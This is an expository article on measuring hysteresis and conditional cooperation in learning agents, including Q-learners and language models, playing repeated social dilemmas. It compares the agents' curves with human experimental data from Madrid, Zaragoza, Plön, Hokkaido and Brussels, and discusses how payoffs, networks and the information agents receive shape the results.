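# Hysteresis and conditional cooperation as behavioural tests for learning agents in repeated social dilemmas

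## What the two tests measure and where they come from

Hysteresis and conditional cooperation are two patterns in how people play repeated social dilemmas. In these games, each player scores more in any single round by defecting, although everyone does better if all cooperate. A player shows hysteresis if they are more likely to cooperate after cooperating themselves than after defecting, given the same behaviour by the others. A player shows conditional cooperation if they are more likely to cooperate when more of the players around them do. Economists and physicists have looked for both patterns in human data, and computer scientists now measure them in artificial agents to see whether the agents play as people do.

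### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the smallest whole numbers that fit: T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0. Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. Some experimenters set P equal to S (a "weak" prisoner's dilemma), so that a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating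 as by defecting.

Much of the work on the two tests puts this game on a network. Each player sits at a node and plays the prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour, but chooses one action per round for all of them. Jung and Hoey call this the Broadcast model. A player's score is the sum over the pairwise games. With the payoffs above, a player with four neighbours, k of whom cooperate, earns 2k by cooperating and 3k + (4 − k) = 2k + 4 by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 4 points more whatever the value of k, but players earn 8 points each if everyone cooperates and 4 each if everyone defects.

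Because a player takes a single action towards all its neighbours, it cannot reward one and punish another in the same round. It can only respond to the neighbourhood as a whole, and the obvious measure of the neighbourhood's behaviour is the share of neighbours that cooperated.

Players in a public goods game usually choose how much to give. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used a standard version with four players. Each player has 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and earns the tokens they keep plus 0.4 times the total in the project. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group in total. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each has 20, and a lone free rider among three full contributors gets 44.

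Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that the network game with one action per player is also a public goods game with yes-or-no contributions. When contributions can vary in size, classifying them as cooperation or defection requires a threshold. Ezaki and colleagues counted any contribution at or above a set fraction of the endowment, for instance 0.4, as cooperation.

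### Learning agents

A learning agent is a program whose chance of cooperating changes with its experience of the game. These agents differ considerably in what they observe.

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation it can recognise, and updates them as it receives payoffs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), the situations are the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and the agent usually picks the action with the higher value but occasionally moves at random. The agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also observe the previous round's outcome. Such agents can learn to respond directly to their partner because they observe its last move.

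The agents of Ezaki and colleagues observe only their own payoff, not their neighbours' actions. If the payoff exceeds a fixed aspiration level, they become more likely to repeat the action they just took, and if it falls short, they become less likely to. Their choices can still follow their neighbours' choices, because cooperative neighbours raise the payoff. An agent that observes its neighbours' actions and one that does not may therefore produce similar data.

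Language models fit the definition more loosely. Their weights stay fixed during a game, but the prompt contains the history of play, so the next choice can depend on it. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran ten-round games between language models this way.

### Two curves

The focal agent is the one whose choices are under analysis. Write a for its action in the last round, and f for the share of its neighbours who cooperated in that round. Two functions then describe its behaviour:

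- P_C(f), the after-cooperation curve: the probability that the agent cooperates now, given a = C and f.
- P_D(f), the after-defection curve: the same probability given a = D and f.

Hysteresis is the gap between the curves, P_C(f) − P_D(f). Conditional cooperation is their slope, that is, how fast they rise with f.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability P_C(f) = 0.4 + 0.4f after cooperating and P_D(f) = 0.2 after defecting, where f is the fraction of its neighbours that cooperated. It responds to its neighbours only after it has cooperated itself, a pattern researchers call moody conditional cooperation. The gap between the two probabilities is 0.2 when no neighbour cooperated and 0.6 when all did, so any single figure for the agent's hysteresis depends on the value of f at which it is measured. Ezaki and colleagues fit a straight line to each curve and compare the intercepts, which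 gives the gap at f = 0. Averaging over f would give a larger figure for this agent.

### What simple strategies score

With a single neighbour, f can only be 0 or 1, so the two curves reduce to four numbers. These numbers also fully describe a memory-one strategy, a rule that sets the probability of cooperating from the previous round alone. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, write them as (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's. In the notation above, these are P_C(1), P_C(0), P_D(1) and P_D(0). Subtraction gives the scores of the well-known strategies. The last row shows, for comparison, a rule that repeats its own last action.

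| Strategy | P_C(1), P_C(0), P_D(1), P_D(0) | Average gap | Slope after C | Slope after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GRIM (memory-one form) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Repeat own last action | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

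Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it has the steepest possible slope and no gap. Strategies that ignore the player's own last move, which Baek and colleagues call reactive, all have no gap. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, is also reactive but has a shallower slope.

GRIM in its original form cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. The memory-one form cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated, so it responds fully to the partner after cooperating but not after defecting. On these two tests, the memory-one form looks like an extreme case of moody conditional cooperation, although it has nothing resembling a mood. Its hysteresis gap is 1 when the partner cooperated and 0 when the partner defected, so an analyst who compared only the intercepts would find no hysteresis.

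Win-stay lose-shift repeats an action that paid well (T or R) and switches after one that paid badly (P or S). The partner's cooperation makes the strategy more likely to cooperate if it cooperated last round and less likely if it defected. The two slopes therefore average to zero, as do the two gaps, which are 1 and −1. Unconditional cooperation has the same averages, which is a good reason to look at the two curves separately before computing anything from them.

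Han and colleagues use the same decomposition under other names. Their "persistence" is the average gap, their "reciprocity" is the average slope, and "matching" is the part in which the slopes differ. They also warn against using p_CD − p_DC to measure reciprocity, as some of the literature does. Those two situations differ in the player's own action as well as the partner's, so the difference equals persistence minus reciprocity. An agent that responds to its partner but has a stronger tendency to repeat its own last action would therefore appear to punish cooperation.

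Real agents also make mistakes or explore. Baek and colleagues model this by letting a player carry out the wrong action with probability ε. Every 1 in the table becomes 1 − ε and every 0 becomes ε, so all gaps and slopes are multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, the error rate Ezaki and colleagues use for their aspiration learners, a slope of 1 would fall to 0.6. Such errors lower the scores but don't turn one pattern into the other.

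They are even useful, because without them there may be nothing to measure. Jung and Hoey note that a network of plain tit-for-tat players reaches full cooperation or full defection within a few rounds. After that, f never changes and one of the two curves gets no data.

### Where the terms come from

The idea of conditional cooperation comes from public goods experiments. In *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, Keser and van Winden (2000) compared groups that stayed together with groups whose members changed. Stable groups contributed significantly more from the first period onward, and Keser and van Winden interpreted the behaviour as conditional cooperation. They inferred this from patterns in the contributions, and Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr wanted more direct evidence.

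Each of 44 students filled in a contribution schedule, a table stating how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each of the 21 possible average contributions, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. Each student also made one unconditional contribution. A random draw picked one member of each group whose table would count, and the other three members' unconditional contributions determined which entry applied. Nobody knew beforehand whose table would count, so everyone had a reason to fill it in seriously. A purely selfish player should have entered zero for every average.

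Thirteen of the 44 students were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others gave. Twenty-two, or half, submitted schedules that rose with the contributions of others, and four of those matched the others' contributions exactly. Another six raised their contributions until the others gave about 10 tokens and then lowered them. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this bias, together with the free riders, could explain why contributions in repeated games tend to decline.

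The slope that Fischbacher and colleagues measured differs slightly from the one defined above. Their students knew they would play only once, so a rising schedule could not be an attempt to build a reputation or keep a partner cooperative, which is why the researchers chose a one-shot game. In a repeated game, the slope is a response to the previous round, and it may reflect a taste for matching others, a calculation about the future, or a habit that cooperative neighbours happen to reward. The design also could not detect hysteresis, because a one-shot game has no previous action.

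The "moody" variant got its name nine years later, when Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, found that people playing on a lattice responded to their neighbours quite differently depending on their own last move. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this before.

Jung and Hoey then turned the description into two requirements for artificial agents, which they called hysteresis and conditionality. They tested separately for each requirement in agents that imitate their neighbours and in agents built on affect control theory, a sociological model in which people act to confirm shared feelings about who they are and what they are doing. Some agents met only one requirement, which a single label of "moody" or "not moody" would not have shown.

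The split loosens the original concept. An agent with P_C(f) = 0.5 + 0.4f and P_D(f) = 0.2 + 0.4f would meet both requirements, since it has a clear gap and a clear slope. But it responds to its neighbours just as strongly after defecting as after cooperating, so it is not moody by the definition of Ezaki and colleagues, which requires the after-defection curve to be flat or falling. When a study reports moody conditional cooperation, it is worth checking which of the two definitions it uses.

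### Two other meanings of hysteresis

In physics, hysteresis usually means that a system's state depends on the direction from which a parameter reached its present value. Some research on cooperation uses the term in the same sense. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) simulated a weak prisoner's dilemma on large networks, slowly raising the temptation to defect and then slowly lowering it. On random networks whose members had varying numbers of neighbours, the level of cooperation at a given temptation could depend on whether temptation was rising or falling, but only if the sweep had first brought the population very close to universal cooperation or universal defection.

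That is a fact about a population, and it may not match hysteresis in the individual. The agents in this model keep their action unless a randomly drawn neighbour earned more, and even then they switch only with some probability. Each agent would therefore show a gap between its two curves. Yet on networks where every agent had the same number of neighbours, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues always found complete reversibility.

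The other meaning comes from machine learning and is easier to confuse with the test, because it also describes learning agents. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), proposed a Q-learner with two learning rates, a higher one for raising its value estimates and a lower one for reducing them. With their rates of 0.1 and 0.01, an agent that expected 0 and received 10 would raise its estimate by 1, while an agent that received −10 would lower it by only 0.1. The lower rate is meant to stop an agent from abandoning a good action because a teammate happened to be exploring. In one coordination game with heavy penalties for a mismatch, ordinary Q-learners settled on the best joint action in 12.1% of trials and hysteretic ones in 99.5%.

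The term is still used in this sense, for example in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which lists "hysteretic learning rates" among the components of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Matignon and colleagues designed the method for teams that share a common goal, where nobody gains by defecting. The name refers to how the agent updates its estimates, so a hysteretic agent in a social dilemma may or may not cooperate more often after its own cooperation than after its own defection.

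## How people behave: the benchmark for comparison

Human players produce different pairs of curves in different experiments. In some, players who have just defected hardly respond to their neighbours. In others, they respond about as much as players who have just cooperated, but from a lower level of cooperation. An agent can therefore match one set of human data but not another, so the claim that it plays like people means little unless the researcher specifies which people and which game.

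### The Madrid experiment

Grujić and colleagues first observed the moody pattern among 169 engineering students in Madrid. They placed each student on a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had eight neighbours. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. A player could earn 56 cents in a round of full cooperation, or 80 cents as the only defector in the neighbourhood. The two actions were labelled blue and yellow, and after every round the screen showed what each neighbour had done and earned.

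The same students played three parts in a row: 47 rounds with fixed partners, 60 with shuffled partners, and 58 with fixed partners again, in new positions on the grid. They knew how the parts would differ but not how long each would last. In the first part, cooperation started above 50% and took about 25 rounds to fall to a fairly steady level near 20%. With shuffled partners, it stayed around 20% from the beginning. It restarted at 32% in the third part, which suggests that some students hoped for more cooperation from stable neighbours, but it soon fell back.

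With fixed partners, students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. After a defection their chance of cooperating stayed low and, if anything, fell as more neighbours cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, describe the conditional cooperators in Madrid with two straight lines:

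- P_C(f) = 0.38 + 0.62f
- P_D(f) = 0.15 − 0.10f

After cooperating, a student would cooperate again with probability 0.38 if no neighbour had cooperated, and with certainty if all eight had. After defecting, the probability of cooperating drops from 0.15 to 0.05 as the number of cooperating neighbours rises from zero to eight. The gap between the two probabilities is 0.23 with no cooperating neighbours and 0.95 with eight.

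These two lines are enough to make cooperation decline. If a share c of a large, well-mixed population cooperates in one round, the expected share in the next round is c × P_C(c) + (1 − c) × P_D(c). Starting from 59%, close to where the students began, the share falls to 48%, 38%, 30% and 25%, and eventually settles at 21%. The students' cooperation fell more slowly but ended at about the same level. Because nobody in the calculation changes strategy, falling cooperation is weak evidence that players are learning to defect.

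Grujić and colleagues compared the first 20 rounds of each fixed-partner part with the last 20. In the third part, the curves did not change significantly. In the first part, the only change was that students became less likely to return to cooperation after a defection.

Average curves hide large differences between people, though. When the researchers simulated a grid on which everyone followed the average curves, cooperation settled at 28% with the curves from the first part and 22% with those from the third, which is close to the real levels. But the simulated players all earned similar amounts and cooperated about equally often, whereas the real group included stubborn defectors and a few stubborn cooperators. So the researchers sorted the students into types:

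| Part of the experiment | Conditional cooperators | Pure defectors | Mostly defectors | Pure cooperators | Mostly cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 125 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Shuffled partners | 92 | 38 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed partners again | 91 | 33 | 36 | 6 | 3 |

Pure players always made the same choice, and "mostly" players made the same choice more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did. Everyone else counted as a conditional cooperator. This category is rather broad, since it would also include a student who chose at random, but the students' own accounts of how they played fit the classification.

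The number of conditional cooperators fell from 125 to 92 when partners changed every round, and did not recover when partners were fixed again. Simulations with this mix of types reproduced both the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings. Matching only the average human curves is therefore an easier test for an artificial population than matching the mix of types as well.

### Zaragoza and Plön

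Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a much larger version with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools around Zaragoza. The payoffs were the same as in Madrid. One group of 625 played on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where a few players had as many as 16 neighbours and many had only two. Earlier simulations had suggested that such a network would especially favour cooperation.

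It made no difference. On both networks cooperation dropped quickly from about 60% to 40% and then drifted down to around 30%. The fitted curves were also alike:

- Lattice: P_C(f) = 0.46 + 0.12f and P_D(f) = 0.35 − 0.15f
- Heterogeneous network: P_C(f) = 0.48 + 0.13f and P_D(f) = 0.31 − 0.03f

The last slope is smaller than its margin of error. Players with two, three and four neighbours all showed the same moody pattern when the researchers analysed each group separately. This suggests that the exact shape of the network matters less than most other features of the experiment, which is convenient for testing agents.

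The after-cooperation slope from Zaragoza is only a fifth of the Madrid slope. Much of the difference may come from who is in each sample. The Madrid lines describe only conditional cooperators, while the Zaragoza lines include everyone, and players who always do the same thing flatten the average. An agent with a slope of 0.4 would look too responsive compared with the Zaragoza lines and not responsive enough compared with the Madrid lines.

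The computer's choices may also account for some of the hysteresis in the Zaragoza data. If a pupil did not choose within 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, repeating the pupil's last action 90% of the time. It made about 10% of all choices. These choices have a hysteresis gap of 0.8 and no slope, so if the fits include them and they occurred evenly throughout the data, they add 0.08 to the gap between the curves. On the lattice that gap is only 0.11 at f = 0, so very little of it would come from the pupils' own choices. At f = 1 the gap is 0.38, far too large for the computer's choices to explain. They matter little in the Madrid data, because in more than 90% of rounds there the computer made at most four of the 169 choices.

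A third experiment, known as Plön after the group that organised it, used 4-by-4 lattices with four neighbours per player. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, compared its 240 fixed-partner players with those of Madrid and the Zaragoza lattice. Plön used a strict prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player earned less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. The instructions also labelled the actions cooperative and non-cooperative, whereas the Spanish experiments used colours.

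All three experiments produced the moody pattern, but the curves differed. In Plön, the after-cooperation curve was considerably steeper and started much lower, because players who had just cooperated rarely did so again when surrounded by defectors. Cooperation also began higher than in Spain and fell further, and no player cooperated in more than 65% of rounds. Grujić and colleagues suspect that the payoffs, the wording or both caused these differences. The comparison cannot separate the two, so human curves measured under one set of payoffs may not carry over to another.

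Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let 20 players at a time move around a partly empty grid. Cooperation still settled near 20%. The moody pattern appeared again among players who cooperated 10% to 50% of the time, even though they could move away from uncooperative neighbours.

### A shifted level instead of a changed slope

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) found something different in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*. They put 200 Hokkaido University students in groups of four to play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game. Half the students kept the same group throughout each game, and the other half got a new group every round.

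In the prisoner's dilemma, each student received 25 yen per round and could either keep it all or pay 15 yen, 5 for each of the three others, who then received 10 yen each. In the public goods game, students could put any whole number of yen from 0 to 25 into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If everyone cooperated fully, each student earned 40 yen per round in either game.

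With fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma, students showed hysteresis, cooperating more after they had cooperated than after they had defected. They also cooperated more when more of the others had just cooperated. Students who had just defected responded this way too, though from a lower level of cooperation, and the strength of the response did not differ significantly between them and students who had just cooperated.

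The term "moody conditional cooperation" thus covers two human patterns. In Madrid, Zaragoza and Plön, a player's last action changed the slope of their response to others' cooperation. After a defection, that response disappeared or turned slightly negative. In Hokkaido, the last action changed the overall level of cooperation but not the slope. An agent whose curves after cooperation and defection rise in parallel would therefore resemble the Hokkaido students but not the Madrid ones, while the reverse would be true of an agent whose curve is flat after defection.

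The results of the public goods game mixed the two patterns. Horita and colleagues split the students by whether they had contributed more than half of their money in the previous round. With fixed partners, both high and low contributors gave more when the others had given more, but the high contributors responded more strongly, and this time the difference was significant. The form of the pattern therefore depended on the game, even within the same laboratory and group of students.

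This experiment doesn't show why its curves differ from those on the lattices, because several conditions changed at once. In Hokkaido, everyone in a closed group played with everyone else, while a lattice player's neighbours also respond to players further away. The payoffs were also different, and the Hokkaido experiment lasted 20 rounds, less than half the length of the first part in Madrid.

### What happens when partners change

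Shuffling partners should remove one reason for conditional cooperation, because players gain little from rewarding or punishing neighbours they will probably never meet again. Researchers have often found that conditional cooperation disappears under shuffling, but not always.

In the Hokkaido prisoner's dilemma, students with shuffled partners did not respond to the others' cooperation, although their own last action still affected their next one. In the public goods game, the response was weaker in shuffled groups but did not disappear. The correlation between a student's contribution and the others' previous contributions was 0.55 in fixed groups and 0.21 in shuffled ones.

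In Madrid the response after cooperation reversed, so conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again the more their neighbours had cooperated. But these students had already played 47 rounds with fixed partners and seen cooperation collapse. The Plön experiment avoided this problem by using new people for its shuffled treatment. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) compared these 160 players with the 240 who had fixed neighbours and found no significant difference. Both groups showed the moody pattern. As more neighbours cooperated, players who had just cooperated became more likely to cooperate again, while those who had just defected became less likely to cooperate.

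| Experiment | Game | Had the players met fixed partners first? | Response to others when partners changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Weak prisoner's dilemma, eight neighbours | Yes | Reversed after cooperation |
| Plön | Strict prisoner's dilemma, four neighbours | No | Same as with fixed partners |
| Hokkaido | Strict prisoner's dilemma, groups of four | No | Absent |
| Hokkaido | Public goods game, groups of four | No | Weaker but present |

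Both experiments are described as shuffling partners, but players saw different information on their screens, which may explain part of the disagreement. Players in Plön did not know what their new neighbours had done before, so they could only react to the people they had just left. In Hokkaido, the screen showed the last decisions of the people now in the group.

Participants in *Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior* (2023) also let one player's behaviour affect how they treated the next. They met each other player only once, but became much less likely to cooperate after a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected. Researchers disagree about the motive, but because some people respond this way, an agent that does the same has not necessarily departed from human behaviour.

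### Two players

People cooperate far more in pairs than in larger groups. Grujić, Eke and colleagues (2012) studied repeated games in groups of various sizes and found that cooperation in pairs first fell and then rose above 80%, unlike in larger groups. One plausible reason is that a player in a pair can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else.

The same study found that rounds earlier than the previous one had no significant effect on people's choices. This supports describing people with memory-one strategies, at least over the short term. For two players, the human benchmark is therefore four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

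Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, supply them for 100-round games in Brussels, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Ninety-two people kept the same partner throughout, and 96 others got a new one each round. Dividing the number of cooperative choices by the number of times each situation occurred gives:

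| Previous round (own action first) | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 94.9% | 80.3% |
| Cooperated, partner defected | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 32.7% | 15.2% |
| Both defected | 10.4% | 12.8% |

(The published table prints 77.38% for mutual cooperation with a fixed partner, but the counts beside it are 3,910 out of 4,122, which is 94.9%.)

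Hysteresis is large in both treatments, with an average gap of 0.55 with a fixed partner and 0.56 with shuffled ones. Conditional cooperation depends much more on the treatment. With a fixed partner, the slope is 0.38 after cooperating and 0.22 after defecting, so people respond in both cases. With shuffled partners, it falls to 0.21 after cooperating and 0.02 after defecting. People with shuffled partners look moody in the strict sense, while those with a fixed partner resemble the Hokkaido students, although their two slopes differ more.

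These averages combine people with very different experiences. With fixed partners, about a third of the participants spent most of the game in mutual cooperation and another third in mutual defection. The 94.9% therefore comes largely from pairs that cooperated successfully, and the four numbers do not describe a typical person's strategy. An agent that plays against copies of itself may never produce such a mixture, so it would be fairer to compare it with the researchers' clusters of similar participants.

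In another experiment, 40 students played with a fixed partner and 40 others played a game of generalised reciprocity, in which people pass help on to someone other than the person who helped them (*Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation in direct reciprocity games than generalized reciprocity games*, 2020). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection influenced later choices more between fixed partners, so human curves from one of these games are a poor standard for an agent in the other.

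### Age, experience and information

Nearly all of these data come from young people. The Zaragoza players were 17 or 18, and the Hokkaido students were 19 on average. The Madrid students were between 18 and 26, according to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2019), which reanalysed their choices.

The players' ages matter because behaviour in these games may change with age. Horita and colleagues cite another experiment that found moody behaviour, by Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2014), whose title describes a transition from reciprocal cooperation to persistent behaviour at the end of adolescence. If so, adults should show less conditional cooperation (flatter curves) and more hysteresis (curves that lie further apart). Most of the available players were at the age of this transition, so an agent that differs from the Zaragoza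 pupils in these two ways may simply resemble an older person.

People's behaviour also changes with experience in the game. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that people experimented for roughly the first 25 rounds, after which many settled into a simpler way of playing. The whole Hokkaido experiment fits within that period. If researchers train an agent for thousands of rounds and freeze it before measuring its curves, they should compare it with people late in a long game. They should compare an agent that is still learning with people in their early rounds.

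People also use the information on the screen, though results differ on how. Players in Madrid and Zaragoza could see what their neighbours earned and apparently ignored it. In the three-way comparison by Grujić and colleagues, people chose the same action as their best-paid neighbour between 63% and 76% of the time, but they had only two actions to choose from, and moving the players to random positions on the grid produced about as many matches.

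*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) reached a different conclusion. In one treatment, groups of 16 saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and in the other they saw only the actions. People who saw the earnings imitated neighbours who earned more, and did so more when the difference in earnings was larger. Because this experiment varied the information directly, it is better evidence that what people are shown can affect their behaviour. Data from people who saw their neighbours' earnings may therefore be a poor benchmark for an agent that never receives that information.

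### Choosing a benchmark

A sensible rule is to compare an agent with people who played the same game, for the same payoffs, in groups of the same size, with the same information and the same partner treatment. These are the main sets of human curves with published numbers:

| Human data | Partners per round | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | P_C(0) to P_C(1) | P_D(0) to P_D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, conditional cooperators only | 8, fixed | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 0.38 to 1.00 | 0.15 to 0.05 |
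| Zaragoza lattice, everyone | 4, fixed | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.20 |
| Zaragoza heterogeneous network, everyone | 2 to 16, fixed | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.28 |
| Brussels, everyone | 1, fixed | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Brussels, everyone | 1, shuffled | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

A Q-learner that plays one opponent and observes the last round is best compared with the Brussels pairs. If its after-defection curve rises from 0.1 to 0.3, it matches people with a fixed partner and should not be failed for not being moody. The same curve from an agent on a lattice with eight neighbours would differ from the Madrid data. For an agent in a four-player public goods game, the Hokkaido contributions are the closest match.

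Some agents have no proper human counterpart in these experiments. The aspiration learners of Ezaki and colleagues observe only their own payoff, while people in all of the network experiments could see what their neighbours had done. Such an agent may still reproduce the human curves, but the researcher should then state that the agent and the people had different information.

When no human experiment matches the agent's game on every point, the best option is to run the same game with people. If that isn't possible, it is better to compare the agent's curves with each of the closest human data sets and report where they agree and differ than to conclude from a single data set that the agent passes.

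## Setting up the game and recording the data

Before drawing an agent's two curves, a researcher has to choose the game, the network, the information each agent receives and the rounds to record. Several of these choices change how much artificial agents cooperate, and the information they receive can determine a test's result before the first round.

### Game and payoffs

The safest choice is to use the payoffs from the human experiment that will serve as the benchmark. However, the agents may then defect almost all the time, which would leave no data for the after-cooperation curve. Making cooperation more rewarding may help, but it is hard to predict by how much. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* used payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 because an earlier rule predicted 45% to 60% cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (here 5) exceeds the number of neighbours (here 4). Cooperation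 still fell to around 30% within about ten rounds, so a short pilot is a better guide than such a rule.

Payoffs also affect which strategy an agent learns. For pairs of Q-learners that observe the previous round and never stop exploring, *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* derives a threshold for the discount factor δ, the weight a learner gives to future payoffs:

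δ_c = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

Here ε is the probability that an agent chooses at random. When the discount factor is above the threshold, win-stay lose-shift should be more stable than constant defection. With T = 1, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.54 if R = 0.8. If R = 0.6, it is 1.31, which no discount factor can reach, so defection should dominate. The formula is a heuristic, but it matched most of the simulations. Lowering R by 0.2 could therefore produce agents that hardly ever cooperate instead of agents with two steep curves.

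Multiplying every payoff by ten may change an agent's behaviour, even though the dilemma stays the same. An aspiration learner with a fixed aspiration level would then treat most outcomes as satisfactory. Han and colleagues found that payoff scale also affects cooperation between language models. Researchers should therefore report the payoff values they used and any rescaling.

### Neighbours and network

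With k neighbours, the share f can take k + 1 values, so the two curves have 2(k + 1) points in total. That is 4 points for a pair, 10 for four neighbours and 18 for eight. More neighbours give a more detailed curve, but the points near f = 1 become very hard to observe. If each neighbour cooperates 30% of the time, independently of the others, four neighbours all cooperate in 0.8% of rounds, and eight all cooperate in fewer than one round in 10,000.

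The number of neighbours also changes what agents learn. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learners on a lattice and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each agent observed only how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one, agents cooperated only when they explored at random. With twelve, a spell of cooperation typically lasted a single round, and agents changed their action in 14% of rounds. Ku and colleagues attribute this to agents facing too many situations to learn a stable response to each. Each added neighbour brings both another partner and more information, so the design doesn't show which of the two matters.

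The shape of the network can make a large difference to learning agents, although it made little difference to the pupils in Zaragoza. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table, to play pairwise games against randomly drawn neighbours. When each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Defection also increased when the researchers randomly rewired some links while keeping the total number the same. Rewiring shortens the paths between agents, which Son and colleagues suggest lets defection spread faster.

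Weng and Lee (2026) also found an effect of network shape in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With the number of neighbours held at four, their agents could sustain cooperation on a grid but not on a random network. The aspiration learners of Ezaki and colleagues, however, produced much the same curves on a lattice, on a random network and in a closed group. It is therefore best to use the benchmark's own network, or at least to repeat the experiment on a second one.

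### Partners and the final round

Running both treatments shows whether an agent's response to its neighbours depends on meeting them again. The comparison is easier with artificial agents than with people, because a researcher can put identical copies of a trained agent into both treatments. Neither copy brings experience from the other treatment, whereas the Madrid students did. But to find out what agents learn under shuffling, the researcher must also train them under it.

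Son and colleagues explain why shuffling partners should discourage cooperation. With their payoffs (T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2, S = −0.3) and a discount factor of 0.99, a player who always cooperates with a fixed tit-for-tat partner earns a total discounted payoff of 20, while one who always defects gets −19.5. With a discount factor of 0.2, both get 0.25, so cooperating has no advantage. Shuffling has a similar effect to lowering the discount factor, because an agent that draws its partners from a larger pool is less likely to meet the same response next time.

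A known final round also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because players can't later reward or punish what happens in it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites a trust-game experiment in which experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was definite. Experimenters can withhold the number of rounds from players, as in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, or end the game with a fixed probability after each round. A probability of 2% gives 50 rounds on average.

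This choice makes no difference to a Q-learner whose input contains no round number, but it may matter a great deal for a language model if its prompt includes "round 9 of 10".

### What the agent observes

After training, when an agent no longer updates its rule, it can respond only to what its input contains. This has a direct consequence for both tests:

| Input to an agent that no longer learns | Can it show hysteresis? | Can it show conditional cooperation? |
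|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the previous round | No | No |
| Neighbours' last actions | No | Yes |
| Own last action | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

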